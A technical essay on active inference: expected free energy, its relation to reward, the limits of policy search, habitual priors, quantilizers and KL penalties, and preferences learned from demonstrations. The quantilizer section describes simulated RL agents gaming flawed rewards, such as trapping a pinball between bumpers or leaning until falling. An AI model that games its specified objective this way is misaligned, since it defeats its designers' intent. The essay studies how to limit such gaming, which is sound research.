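If the agent has the first preferences but the floor is dark, its sensor gives one of four readings there at random. The entropy of the readings is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The long route ends on the floor 40 per cent of the time, so this ambiguity adds 0.55 to its score and brings it to 0.68. The short route still has the lower score of 0.60, so the agent now chooses it, accepting a one-in-five chance of the hole to avoid a noisy sensor. The penalty applies even if those four readings never occur anywhere else, so that any one of them would tell the agent exactly where it was.

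Novelty depends on why an outcome is uncertain. Suppose the lights are back on and the short route crosses a plank over the hole. The agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the plank always holds and a 20 per cent chance that it always breaks. Crossing once would show which is true, so the expected information gain is the entropy of an 80:20 split, about 0.50. That lowers the short route's score from 0.60 to 0.10, just below the long route's 0.13, so the agent is now more likely to cross the plank than to take the long route. If the 20 per cent came from gusts of wind whose frequency the agent already knew, crossing would teach it nothing and the score would stay at 0.60.

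Torresan and colleagues use separate novelty terms for the part of the model that describes how actions change states, as with the plank, and the part that describes which sensor readings each state produces. Both terms shrink as the agent learns, but ambiguity doesn't, because learning doesn't make a sensor less noisy.

Some papers arrange the score differently. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) writes it as

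$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)] - \text{salience} - \text{novelty}$$

Salience is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state it is in. In this version the preferences apply to observations, and salience is part of another way to split the same total that risk and ambiguity make up. If the agent prefers all observations equally, the preference term is the same for every policy and the agent only seeks information. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) presents this as one of several established methods that result from deleting terms from $G$. Deleting the information terms instead leaves ordinary expected utility.

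The choice of policy can depend on whether the preferences apply to states or observations. If an agent's sensor gives the same reading everywhere, every policy leads to the same observations, so preferences over observations can't distinguish the goal from the hole. Preferences over states still can, because the agent's model predicts where each policy leads. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) therefore warns against treating the two forms of risk as automatically interchangeable.

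### Matching preferences is not maximising utility

The risk term splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q \,\|\, C] = -\sum_s Q(s) \ln C(s) \;-\; H[Q]$$

If $\ln C(s)$ is the utility of state $s$, the first part is expected utility with its sign reversed. A plain utility maximiser would minimise only that part. The second part lowers the score of policies whose outcomes are uncertain, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open.

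In the original example, the split is 1.10 − 0.50 for the short route, 0.80 − 0.67 for the long one and 1.66 − 0 for staying put. The long route has both the lowest first part and the lowest total, so a utility maximiser would choose it too.

The two rules disagree once the agent has crossed the plank and found it sound. The short route now leads to the goal with certainty, so it has the highest expected utility. But it has no entropy or novelty left, so its $G$ is $\ln(1/0.80)$, or 0.22. The long route's $G$ is still lower, at 0.13, so the agent goes back to favouring the long route, even though it misses the goal four times in ten.

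This is a more extreme case of the mismatch described earlier, and a larger $\beta$ again fixes it. Every entry of $C$ is raised to the power $\beta$ and rescaled, so the present preferences correspond to $\beta = 1$. The agent chooses the safe plank once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.17. At $\beta = 2$ the preferences become roughly (0.947, 0.053, 0.0001), and the agent refuses the untested plank but uses one it knows to be sound, the reverse of its choices at $\beta = 1$. Changing $\gamma$ wouldn't help, because $\gamma$ multiplies the whole score, whereas $\beta$ multiplies only the utilities.

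Da Costa and colleagues associate minimising risk with risk-averse decisions. That fits the first preferences, under which the agent strongly avoids the hole, but it doesn't hold in general. With preferences of (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), the original short route scores 0.14 and a path certain to reach the goal scores 0.22, so the agent prefers the short route, even though it falls into the hole one time in five. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) concludes that active inference favours predictable observations, but its formula uses the probability of observations under the policy instead of a separate preference distribution. This substitution can reverse the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

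Rewards assigned to outcomes can't reproduce this behaviour exactly. Suppose $C$ gives two outcomes a probability of 0.5 each. A policy that leads to either one for certain has a risk of $\ln 2$, and a policy that tosses a fair coin between them has a risk of zero, so the agent strictly prefers the coin toss. But the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the two rewards, so it can't exceed both. To reproduce the agent's preference, a reward would have to depend on the agent's predictions as well as the outcome.

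### Can an agent do without reward?

Friston's group has long presented active inference as an alternative to reward. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, give the example of an owl hunting a field mouse. If the owl doesn't know where the mouse is, it should first fly to a vantage point and look. It couldn't choose this move from a table of the value of each state of the world, because the right move depends on what the owl knows. They conclude that agents should choose policies using a function of their beliefs, and that free energy is such a function.

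The owl example is a good argument against choosing actions by the value of the current state alone, but a weaker one against using reward. An owl that is rewarded only for catching mice, and plans under uncertainty, will also fly to the vantage point, because looking first makes a catch more likely. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that a standard method handles this by treating the agent's beliefs as the states of a larger problem, but they object that the method can be computationally intractable.

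Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, make the stronger claim that an active inference agent needs no explicit reward signal, because reward is just another observation that the agent may or may not prefer. They concede that the contrast between rewards and preferences is in one sense false, since each can be converted into the other. But they insist that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while their agent visits outcomes in proportion to its preferences. The coin toss shows that this difference is real, and the safe plank shows that a designer might not want it.

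Their experiment compared an active inference agent with two reinforcement learners on FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. One reinforcement learner used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and the other was a Bayesian learner with a model of the environment. When the reward was removed, the active inference agent explored to improve its model. The Q-learner did not, but the Bayesian learner explored in a similar way. Exploration without reward therefore seems to come from tracking uncertainty about the model, which reinforcement learners can also do.

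Sajid and colleagues also argue that active inference avoids the problem of badly written reward functions by replacing them with prior preferences. The goal-floor-hole example counts against this. Moving 0.09 of probability from the floor to the hole was enough to send the agent along the dangerous route, so a badly written preference can do as much harm as a badly written reward. Torresan and colleagues also note that researchers testing active inference on reinforcement learning tasks commonly use the task's reward signal as the observation the agent prefers.

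Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active inference agent maximises reward. They assume that the agent knows the rewards and how actions change states, and they let $\beta$ grow without limit. The standard scheme then chooses the best action when the agent plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further.

A fixed sequence of actions can't react to what happens on the way. Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A prize lies under the left cup in the red room and under the right cup in the blue room. A corridor leads to the same prize with probability 0.6. Opening the door and then lifting a cup chosen in advance succeeds half the time, so the standard agent takes the corridor. An agent that planned to look at the room's colour before choosing a cup would open the door and always get the prize. Planning again at every step doesn't solve this, because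 the first step has already taken the agent into the corridor.

*Sophisticated Inference* addresses this problem with a recursive scheme. The agent works out the best action for each situation it might meet, starting from the last step, and scores earlier actions on the assumption that it will act well later. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the same limit this scheme maximises reward over any finite number of steps. It coincides with backward induction, the classic method of planning from the last step to the first. When the agent has to infer its state from observations, the result also requires that inference to be exact, and practical versions of the scheme generally only approximate it.

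As $\beta$ grows, utility outweighs both the entropy of future states and the ambiguity, until these two terms only break ties between policies with equal expected reward. The proof that active inference maximises reward therefore holds only where its distinctive terms have almost no effect. At moderate $\beta$ those terms do affect behaviour, and the designer's choice of $\beta$ determines how much reward the agent will give up for them. Sajid and colleagues consider it an advantage that active inference has no separate parameter for weighing exploration against reward, though they acknowledge that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role.

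### Does the score follow from the free energy principle?

Adding an exploration bonus to a reward function is common in reinforcement learning. Active inference claims to be more principled, on the grounds that its information-seeking terms follow from the free energy principle. This is a theory of self-organising systems, brains included, which describes them as minimising *variational free energy*:

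$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid o)}\left[\ln Q(s \mid o) - \ln P(o, s)\right] \;\ge\; -\ln P(o)$$

Here $o$ is an observation the agent has already made, and $Q(s \mid o)$ is its belief about the state that produced it. The right-hand side is surprise, so reducing $F$ lowers an upper bound on surprise. Friston and colleagues extend this to planning with a consistency argument. If an agent minimises free energy, and its present choices determine its future observations, then it should expect to pick policies that minimise free energy in the future.

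Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that the argument doesn't single out $G$, because there is more than one way to define the free energy of a future that hasn't happened. They propose what they consider the natural definition, which they call the Free Energy of the Future, and compare the two:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\left[\ln Q(s \mid o) - \ln \tilde P(o, s)\right]$$

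$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\left[\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde P(o, s)\right]$$

$\tilde P$ is the generative model biased towards preferred outcomes. The first formula, the Free Energy of the Future (FEF), has the same form as $F$ but averages over the observations that the agent expects to make. The second, $G$, replaces the agent's belief after it observes, $Q(s \mid o)$, with its belief beforehand, $Q(s \mid \pi)$. The two differ by the expected information gain, so $G = \mathrm{FEF} - \text{information gain}$. On this account, $G$ favours seeking information because its definition subtracts this term. If reading a signpost would settle a 50:50 question, for example, it makes $G$ lower than the FEF by $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

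When the agent can see its state directly, the Free Energy of the Future equals the expected surprise. In the goal-floor-hole example, its values are 1.10, 0.80 and 1.66, which rank the policies as a utility maximiser would. The disputes about the origin of $G$ and about reward then concern the same term, the entropy of the predicted outcomes.

Millidge and colleagues go further and conclude that the Free Energy of the Future actively discourages exploration. That conclusion depends on their splitting $\tilde P$ differently for the two formulas. If they used the split they chose for $G$ in both, information gain would drop out of the Free Energy of the Future, and an agent that minimised it would be indifferent to information for its own sake rather than averse to it. Their main point still holds, because the formula doesn't reward information under either split.

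Millidge and colleagues also object that $G$ is usually the wrong kind of bound on expected surprise. The Free Energy of the Future is never less than the expected surprise, so reducing it lowers an upper bound. With accurate inference, $G$ is never more than the expected surprise, and an agent can reduce it by collecting information without making its preferred outcomes any more likely. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) does derive an upper bound from expected free energy for systems that settle into a steady state, but that bound is on a different quantity, the surprise of the system's own future state. They think this derivation leaves the problem unsolved, because it relies on another free energy that itself needs a justification.

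Their proposed replacement is the divergence between the agent's predictions and its preferences, taken over states and observations together. It keeps the information gain. It equals $G$ without the ambiguity penalty, so in the dark-floor example the agent would go back to the long route. When the agent sees its state directly, as in the basic goal-floor-hole example, there is no ambiguity and the two scores agree. In his later thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) organises exploration methods around a distinction between "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. In the example, expected surprise is an evidence objective, risk is a divergence objective, and the difference between them is the entropy of the predictions.

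Defenders of $G$ have answered in two ways. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) derives the form of $G$ from a version of the free energy principle that covers whole paths through time instead of single moments. The paper also argues that $G$ combines two accepted standards of good behaviour, Bayesian decision theory for pursuing goals and optimal experimental design for gathering information. Even someone who doubts the derivation could use $G$ for this second reason, though it doesn't settle how much weight each standard should get.

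The other answer is to construct a variational free energy that includes $G$. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) builds on a theorem that adds priors over future states and actions to an ordinary variational free energy. The result equals the average of $G$ over policies, plus a complexity term and a constant. An agent with the right priors can therefore plan by minimising a variational free energy. But someone still has to choose those priors, and a different choice would give a different score, so much of the original objection still applies.

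*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) examines whether the various formulas for $G$ can share one definition and one justification. It finds one starting point that yields all the formulas but that nobody has justified, and another that has a known justification but yields only two of them, including risk over states plus ambiguity. The later journal version adds that earlier work had unified the formulas using the free energy principle, but only for systems without random fluctuations.

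The starting point for all the formulas also limits which preferences a designer can specify, because preferences over observations must be compatible with the agent's model of its sensors. Suppose a light comes on 70 per cent of the time when the agent is at the goal and never anywhere else. Even an agent that is always at the goal sees the light only 70 per cent of the time. A designer who gives the light a probability of 0.9 therefore contradicts the model, because no preference over states can produce that probability.

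## How many policies the agent can consider, and what limits them

In standard active inference, the agent gives a probability to every possible policy, or sequence of actions, up to a planning horizon. With $|U|$ actions and a horizon of $T$ steps there are $|U|^T$ policies, so each extra step multiplies the work by the number of actions (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021, *Branching Time Active Inference*). Four actions over ten steps give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, and eight actions over 15 steps give about 35 trillion (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023, *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*). A throttle that can take any value in a range gives infinitely many, even for a single step.

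Even an agent that scored all 1,048,576 sequences would leave out most possible behaviour, because there are far more rules that give an action for every state than there are fixed sequences. A grid of 100 squares with four actions allows about 10⁶⁰ such rules, even counting only those that stay the same at every step. Working agents therefore score only a small fraction of the possible policies, or avoid scoring them one at a time, and these shortcuts affect which behaviour they can find.

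### Lists, samples and trees

The simplest shortcut is to give the agent a fixed list of policies. If no listed sequence starts by reversing, the mountain-car agent can't plan its way up the hill, however good its model and preferences are. Replanning at every step helps a little, because the agent can then combine parts of different listed sequences.

Random sampling doesn't require listing every sequence, but it works only when good sequences are fairly common. In the three-by-three grid of Torresan and colleagues, six of the 256 sequences reached the far corner, so 100 random draws would include at least one of them 91 per cent of the time. If only six of the 1,048,576 ten-step sequences worked, 100 draws would include one about 0.06 per cent of the time.

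Tree search builds plans one action at a time and mostly extends promising branches. Champion and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses the next branch to extend by adding a bonus to each action's estimated score. The bonus is larger for actions that have been tried less often, and it grows slowly while an action is not chosen, so the search eventually returns to every action. Memory use depends on how many branches the search extends instead of on $|U|^T$.

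A trained habit network can guide the same search. Champion and colleagues describe an earlier agent, built by Fountas and others, that chose branches by

$$U(s,a) = -\tilde G(s,a) + c\,\frac{Q(a \mid s)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $\tilde G$ is the estimated expected free energy, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried action $a$ in state $s$, $c$ is a constant and $Q(a \mid s)$ is the network's probability for the action. This makes the search much faster when the habits are good. But the bonus for an untried action never exceeds $c\,Q(a \mid s)$. If $c = 1$ and the network gives reversing a probability of 0.02, the search will never try it unless its initial estimate is within 0.02 of the best alternative's. A habit network can thus hide a good action from the agent without ruling it out.

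Pruning has a similar effect. Sophisticated inference, the recursive scheme that plans a response to each situation the agent might meet, takes even more computation than scoring sequences. Paul and colleagues estimate that it would need about 3.5 × 10⁴³ calculations for eight actions, 100 states and 15 steps. To make it feasible, the scheme stops exploring an action when its probability falls below a threshold such as 1/16. Suppose there are four actions and three of them look equally good. The fourth falls below the threshold if its immediate score is worse by more than $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. The agent then misses anything valuable further along that branch, so it can rule out actions that look bad at first but help later, such as reversing away from the summit.

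### How far ahead the agent has to plan

The computation needed for search also depends on the agent's preferences. Paul and colleagues compared two sets of preferences for the same grid. One favoured only the goal square, while the other also graded the squares in between, so the agent could move towards a better square before the goal was within reach. With a preference for the goal alone, the agent had to plan all eight steps of the route to find the best move, because it had no reason to prefer any of the squares where shorter plans ended. With graded preferences, planning four steps ahead was enough. If the agent has four actions to choose from at each step, that reduces the number of sequences from 65,536 to 256.

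Graded preferences contain information about the route, so a person who writes them does part of the agent's planning. In the mountain car task, grading positions by their distance from the summit would mislead an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. A correct grading has to rate some positions on the left-hand slope higher than the valley floor, and the designer would know this only after working out the route. Paul and colleagues also let an agent learn the grading from rewards. That agent needed to plan only one step ahead. It improved with practice but never did as well as an agent that planned in depth.

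The in-depth planner uses dynamic programming. It works backwards from the last step and stores a score for every action in every state at each step, so it never has to score a later step twice. For 100 states, four actions and 30 steps, the table has 12,000 entries, whereas there are about 10¹⁸ action sequences of that length. The planner produces a rule for choosing an action in each state at each step, rather than a fixed sequence of actions.

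In tests on grids of up to 900 squares, the planner could look 80 steps ahead, and in the harder versions a quarter of its movements and observations were noisy. It did about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard reinforcement learner that also learns a model of its environment. It did better than Dyna-Q when the goal moved every ten episodes, because it could replace its preference without relearning anything else. At first it was slower than an agent moving at random, because it spent the early episodes exploring to learn how the grid worked.

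Dynamic programming considers every behaviour that its table can represent. It is limited by the size of the table, which needs a row for every state. A robot arm with eight joints, each in one of ten positions, has 100 million states, not counting the objects around it.

### Planning within a tutor's habits

For a robot like this, demonstrations can narrow the search. In *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, Matsumoto and Tani (2020) trained a neural network on recorded runs to predict a robot's joint angles and the positions of nearby objects. The network has a few random hidden variables $z_t$ at each step and learns how likely their next values are, given what has happened so far. This learned distribution describes the robot's habitual movements but does not specify which outcome anyone wants, so it is not a prior preference.

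The person supplies the goal separately, as the positions that the gripper and objects should have at the end. The planner then looks for values of the hidden variables that minimise

$$\text{goal error} + w\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(z_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid \text{history})\right]$$

The first term is the mismatch between the planned run and the given start and goal. The second, weighted by $w$, penalises movements that depart from habit. Here $q$ is the planned distribution of the hidden variables and $p$ is the habitual one.

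Matsumoto and Tani's main test used a simulated arm with eight joints. It had to grasp one of two blocks and put it on one of two discs, with the objects in slightly different places each time. The tutor was a human-built program that produced the 120 training runs by converting the objects' positions into sequences of pre-recorded movements. Matsumoto and Tani tested the planner on 20 new layouts, ten times each, and compared it with two alternatives that learned from the same runs. One had random variables only at the first step, and these determined the whole movement. The other was a forward model, which predicts what the robot will sense next from its present state and movement. To plan with it, the algorithm searches directly for a sequence of joint angles that the model predicts will end at the goal.

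| Planner | Tasks completed | Error when predicting one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual prior at every step | 86.0% | 0.0086 |
| Random variables at the first step only | 68.0% | 0.0107 |
| Forward model | 0.0% | 0.0119 |

The forward model predicted single steps nearly as well as the others, so poor prediction doesn't explain why it never succeeded. Matsumoto and Tani suggest that its search combined joint angles in ways that never occurred in training. The model's predictions are unreliable for such combinations, and a search that minimizes predicted error tends to select those whose error the model underestimates. They also attribute their planner's better results to its smaller search space, but it searches six random variables per step against eight joint angles, which is only a small reduction. The planner's penalty for unusual movements probably matters more.

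The forward model that scored zero had no added constraints, such as a penalty for jerky motion. Engineers often add these, so the result doesn't show that forward models can't plan. The habitual planner was also sensitive to $w$, which Matsumoto and Tani had to set by trial and error. Halving $w$ cut the success rate from 86.0 to 51.5 per cent, and multiplying it by 2.5 cut the rate to 60.5 per cent. With too little weight, the plans were inaccurate at the moment of grasping, and with too much, they stuck to the training runs and missed the goal.

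A simpler experiment shows that learned habits can exclude routes the agent could take. Matsumoto and Tani trained a simulated agent on hand-drawn paths that ran to a fork and then turned to a goal area on the left or the right. The agent planned well for new goals inside those areas but missed all ten goals placed between them. It could have reached these by going straight on at the fork, but it turned towards the left goal area from its training. Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, extended the method to a physical humanoid robot and to goals that are continuing activities, such as lifting an object up and down. They still trained the robot on examples of each type of goal.

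An agent can also acquire habits without a tutor. Han, Tani and Doya (2021), in *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference*, put a simulated robot with four cameras in a maze with two possible goal areas. As it explored, it received a reward of 100 for reaching whichever area was active and −2.5 for each collision. Since it couldn't see which area was active, it learned to visit one and then the other. Han and colleagues then gave it the camera images it would see at one of the areas. The agent planned up to eight steps ahead, with a penalty for departing from its habits, and went directly to that area. It could still avoid walls, a skill it had learned through reward.

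This proof of concept shows that a useful habitual prior doesn't require examples, though Han and colleagues don't report a success rate for the planned runs. People provided information through the rewards and the goal images instead. Unlike a prior learned from a tutor, this kind favours whatever earned reward during practice. If people had forgotten to penalise collisions, driving into walls could have become a habit, whereas a tutor would probably have avoided walls without being told to.

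### Quantilizers

The forward model failed because its search exploited errors in the model. An agent can exploit errors in its goal in the same way, which is a reason to limit its choices to what people might do, even when it has enough compute for an unlimited search. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized this idea as a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives an example of a flawed goal, in which an agent must make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

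A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, $b(a)$, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and picks one of these at random in proportion to $b$. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, the quantilizer's probabilities $p_q$ therefore satisfy

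$$\sum_a p_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{b(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_b[c]$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The method's main attraction is that the agent doesn't need to know what the cost is. Suppose that once in 100,000 decisions, human traders make a trade that crashes the market, and that this trade is also the most profitable. A maximiser makes it every time, while a 0.01-quantilizer makes it once in 1,000 decisions.

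The same limit applies when the agent delegates its task. An agent that only has to do well enough might build a maximiser to do the task for it, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if people rarely would.

A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* recommends a simpler approximation, which is to draw $N$ actions from the base distribution and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its probability rises by a factor of at most $N$. With ten draws, the average cost is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, the same limit as for a 0.1-quantilizer. The approximation is slightly less effective, since on average it outranks 91 per cent of the base distribution and the quantilizer outranks 95 per cent. Taylor proved that if we know only that the average cost under the base distribution is low, no method gets more utility than a quantilizer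 for the same worst-case guarantee.

### Quantilizing a tutor's runs

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses human demonstrations as the base distribution. The agent ranks the recorded runs by an explicit reward, which may be flawed, and imitates only the highest-ranked fraction. Carey treats the true reward as the explicit reward plus a hidden reward that nobody wrote down, and assumes that the tutor's average hidden reward is at least $-k$. How the agent should act then depends on how large the hidden harms and benefits can be.

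If hidden rewards can't be positive, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$ relative to its explicit reward, and it has the best guarantee of any method. If hidden benefits are unlimited but no action can do more than a known amount of hidden harm, either pure imitation or pure maximising has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation is safe. For example, suppose half the tutor's runs bring a large hidden benefit and the other half an equally large hidden harm. The tutor's average is acceptable, but if the harmful runs have the higher explicit rewards, a 0.5-quantilizer imitates only those.

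Carey tested this on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. The mountain car earned reward for being far to the right, so the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. A one-legged hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three.

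The results were weaker against plain imitation. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly won on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's agents were neural networks trained by behaviour cloning on the selected runs. A tenth of the 380 pinball recordings is only 38 runs, so selecting the best runs may have hurt performance more by reducing the amount of data than it helped by improving the data's quality.

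The bound also weakens when the agent makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in succession and the tutor would take each with a probability of 0.1, so the tutor would cause the disaster once in ten billion runs. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to every step separately would cause it every time if each of these actions scored highest at its step. Quantilizing whole runs, as Carey did, limits the agent to ten times the tutor's rate, but then the tutor has to supply enough complete runs.

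### KL penalties

A softer way to keep an agent close to trusted behaviour is to subtract a penalty from its reward for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

and the best policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp(r(a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a')\,\exp(r(a')/\lambda)}$$

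A large $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to the reference policy, and a small one lets it pursue the reward. Developers commonly use this penalty when they train language models on rewards estimated from human comparisons, using the model before that training as the reference. Matsumoto and Tani's planner applies a penalty of the same form to its hidden variables. The standard active inference formula for choosing a policy also has a penalty of this form, with $-G$ as the reward, $1/\gamma$ as $\lambda$ and a reference that gives every listed policy equal probability.

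The penalty limits the average departure from the reference policy, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, which matters for rare disasters. Suppose people cause a disaster once in 100,000 decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000, and its KL divergence from the base distribution is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. With a KL penalty of $\lambda = 1$ and a faulty reward that gives the disaster 10.4 more than every other action, the agent causes the disaster about one time in four, yet its divergence is only 2.29. Two agents can therefore be equally close to human behaviour by this measure and differ in their risk of disaster by a factor of about 2,500.

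Capping the difference between the highest and lowest rewards at $R$ restores a guarantee, because no action can then become more than $e^{R/\lambda}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. When $R = 2.3\lambda$, this is again the tenfold limit. Carey warns that methods which choose the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and imitation have no such limit when actions are continuous. These methods put all their probability on one point, where losses can be arbitrarily large.

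### Missed solutions and rare disasters

All these limits can exclude better solutions. The agent that couldn't go straight on at the fork missed goals that were easy to reach. If people try a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000, and it will never choose a plan that has zero probability under the base distribution. MIRI accepts that quantilizing reduces the benefits of a capable agent along with the risks. The loss is small where people already perform well and the agent only needs to be reliably good, but large where the best solutions are ones people rarely think of, as with some of the moves that Go programs play.

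Lowering $q$ recovers some of these solutions, but it also raises the limit on harm. That limit also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people occasionally take disastrous actions that score well, a quantilizer takes them more often than people do. A base distribution learned from recordings may be worse than the people it imitates, because a neural network usually gives some probability to actions that no tutor took.

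Checking for rare disasters takes a lot of data. Carey's largest set had 3,835 runs. If a tutor recorded that many without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,280, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A 0.01-quantilizer could then cause a disaster in almost 8 per cent of its runs. To bring that down to 0.1 per cent, the tutor would need about 300,000 runs without a disaster.

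## Turning demonstrations into preferences

A person who can't write down a preference distribution may still be able to convey one through demonstrations. Several methods use recordings of a tutor to infer which states are desirable, give those states a high probability in the agent's preference distribution $C$, and let the agent choose its own actions. In principle, the recordings don't need to include the tutor's actions, since the agent has its own model of how its actions change the state.

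The methods differ mainly in how much of the run goes into $C$. If $C$ covers only the final state, the agent has to find the whole route. If it covers every state along the way, the agent only has to work out how to reproduce the tutor's movements. Researchers have tried both extremes and some intermediate choices on the mountain car task.

### Riding through an altered landscape

Friston and colleagues began their 2009 experiment with a desired distribution for the car, concentrated on being parked at the summit. They then gave the landscape an artificial force that would produce this distribution without any driving. The total force on the car was

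$$\text{gravity} + \text{friction} + v + \sigma\big(a + c(x, \dot x)\big)$$

Here $v$ is a push from outside, $a$ is the throttle and $c$ is the artificial force, a quadratic function of the car's position $x$ and velocity $\dot x$. The function $\sigma$ limits the combined effect of $a$ and $c$ to what the engine could produce. Friston and colleagues adjusted the coefficients of $c$ to minimize the KL divergence between the car's long-run distribution and the desired one. With the adjusted force, the car first rolled up the opposite hill and then went all the way to the summit.

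The agent rode in this car for 16 trials of 32 time-bins each, with the throttle switched off. On every trial, a random push drove the car away from the summit and the artificial force brought it back. The agent fitted its model to these motions, and by the end its estimates of the coefficients were roughly right. It then expected to end up at the summit from any position.

For the test, Friston and colleagues removed the artificial force, stopped the agent's learning and switched on the throttle. The agent still predicted the motion it had experienced in the altered landscape, and it adjusted the throttle to reduce the difference between this prediction and what it sensed. The car therefore reversed, climbed to the summit and stayed there. Staying required a small continuous force, because the ordinary hill doesn't hold the car in place.

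### Who solved the control problem?

This agent works without reward only in the narrow sense that it never calculates a reward or the value of a state. The artificial force already contains the solution. Since the formula adds $a$ and $c$, an agent in the ordinary landscape could drive to the summit by setting its throttle to $c(x, \dot x)$ at every moment, which makes $c$ a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. Friston and colleagues found this policy by numerical optimisation before the agent's first ride, using the desired distribution in place of a reward function.

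They anticipate this objection and grant that one could say they did "all the hard work" when they built the landscape. They answer that the agent only has to learn a model of what it senses, which is a simpler and better understood problem than optimising a policy. This fairly describes how they divided the work, but it doesn't show that anyone can solve the mountain car problem without optimising a policy somewhere.

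Friston and colleagues also gave the agent the true form of the equations of motion and told it about the random pushes, so it only had to estimate a few coefficients. They argue that learning the form is the same kind of problem, because a prior can switch individual coefficients on or off, but they didn't test this.

The rides demonstrated states without actions, but what the agent learned is more robust than a copy of the throttle settings. When Friston and colleagues added a wind that the agent didn't expect, it adjusted its throttle to oppose the wind and the car still reached the summit. A policy that returned $c(x, \dot x)$ would have applied the same throttle at a given position and velocity with or without the wind.

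The agent expects the whole motion, including the reversing. With a stronger engine, it should still back up the left-hand slope, as an agent copying a recording would. It prefers a particular way of driving to the summit and has no separate preference for reaching the summit that it could pursue by a shorter route.

These preferences are also beliefs about how the car moves, so contrary evidence can weaken them. Friston and colleagues simulated this by reducing the agent's confidence in what it had learned. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. With less confidence it only moved to and fro at the bottom of the valley, and with less still it moved only as gravity pulled it, because what the agent sensed outweighed what it had learned to expect. Stopping the agent's learning before the test may have mattered for the same reason. An agent that kept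 learning might have discovered that the ordinary landscape doesn't carry cars to the summit, and stopped expecting to reach it.

### A timetable from five drives

In Çatal and colleagues' 2019 experiment, the agent first learned how the car behaves by observing the results of random throttle settings. The random controller repeated its previous setting nine times out of ten, because settings that changed at every step would mostly have cancelled out and left the car near the valley floor. A person then drove the car to the summit five times, each from a different starting position. The agent's model converted these drives into sequences of internal states, and the researchers used the states at each time step to define $C$ for that step.

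The five drives varied at the start and agreed at the end, so $C$ was broad for early steps and narrow for late ones. If $C$ is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a deviation of $d$ from its centre adds $d^2/2\sigma^2$ to a policy's score. If $\sigma$ is 1 at the start and 0.1 at the end, the same deviation adds 100 times as much at the end. The agent therefore had some freedom in its route to the summit but very little in where it finished. Çatal and colleagues compare this $C$ to a reward that arrives only when the car reaches the top.

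To choose its actions, the agent generated random throttle sequences, predicted where each would lead and calculated each sequence's expected free energy. The sequences with the lowest expected free energy reached the summit. Çatal and colleagues also trained a network to minimise expected free energy by picking actions directly, without sampling sequences. They report that the network consistently reached the summit from any starting position, but give no success rates or comparison with other methods.

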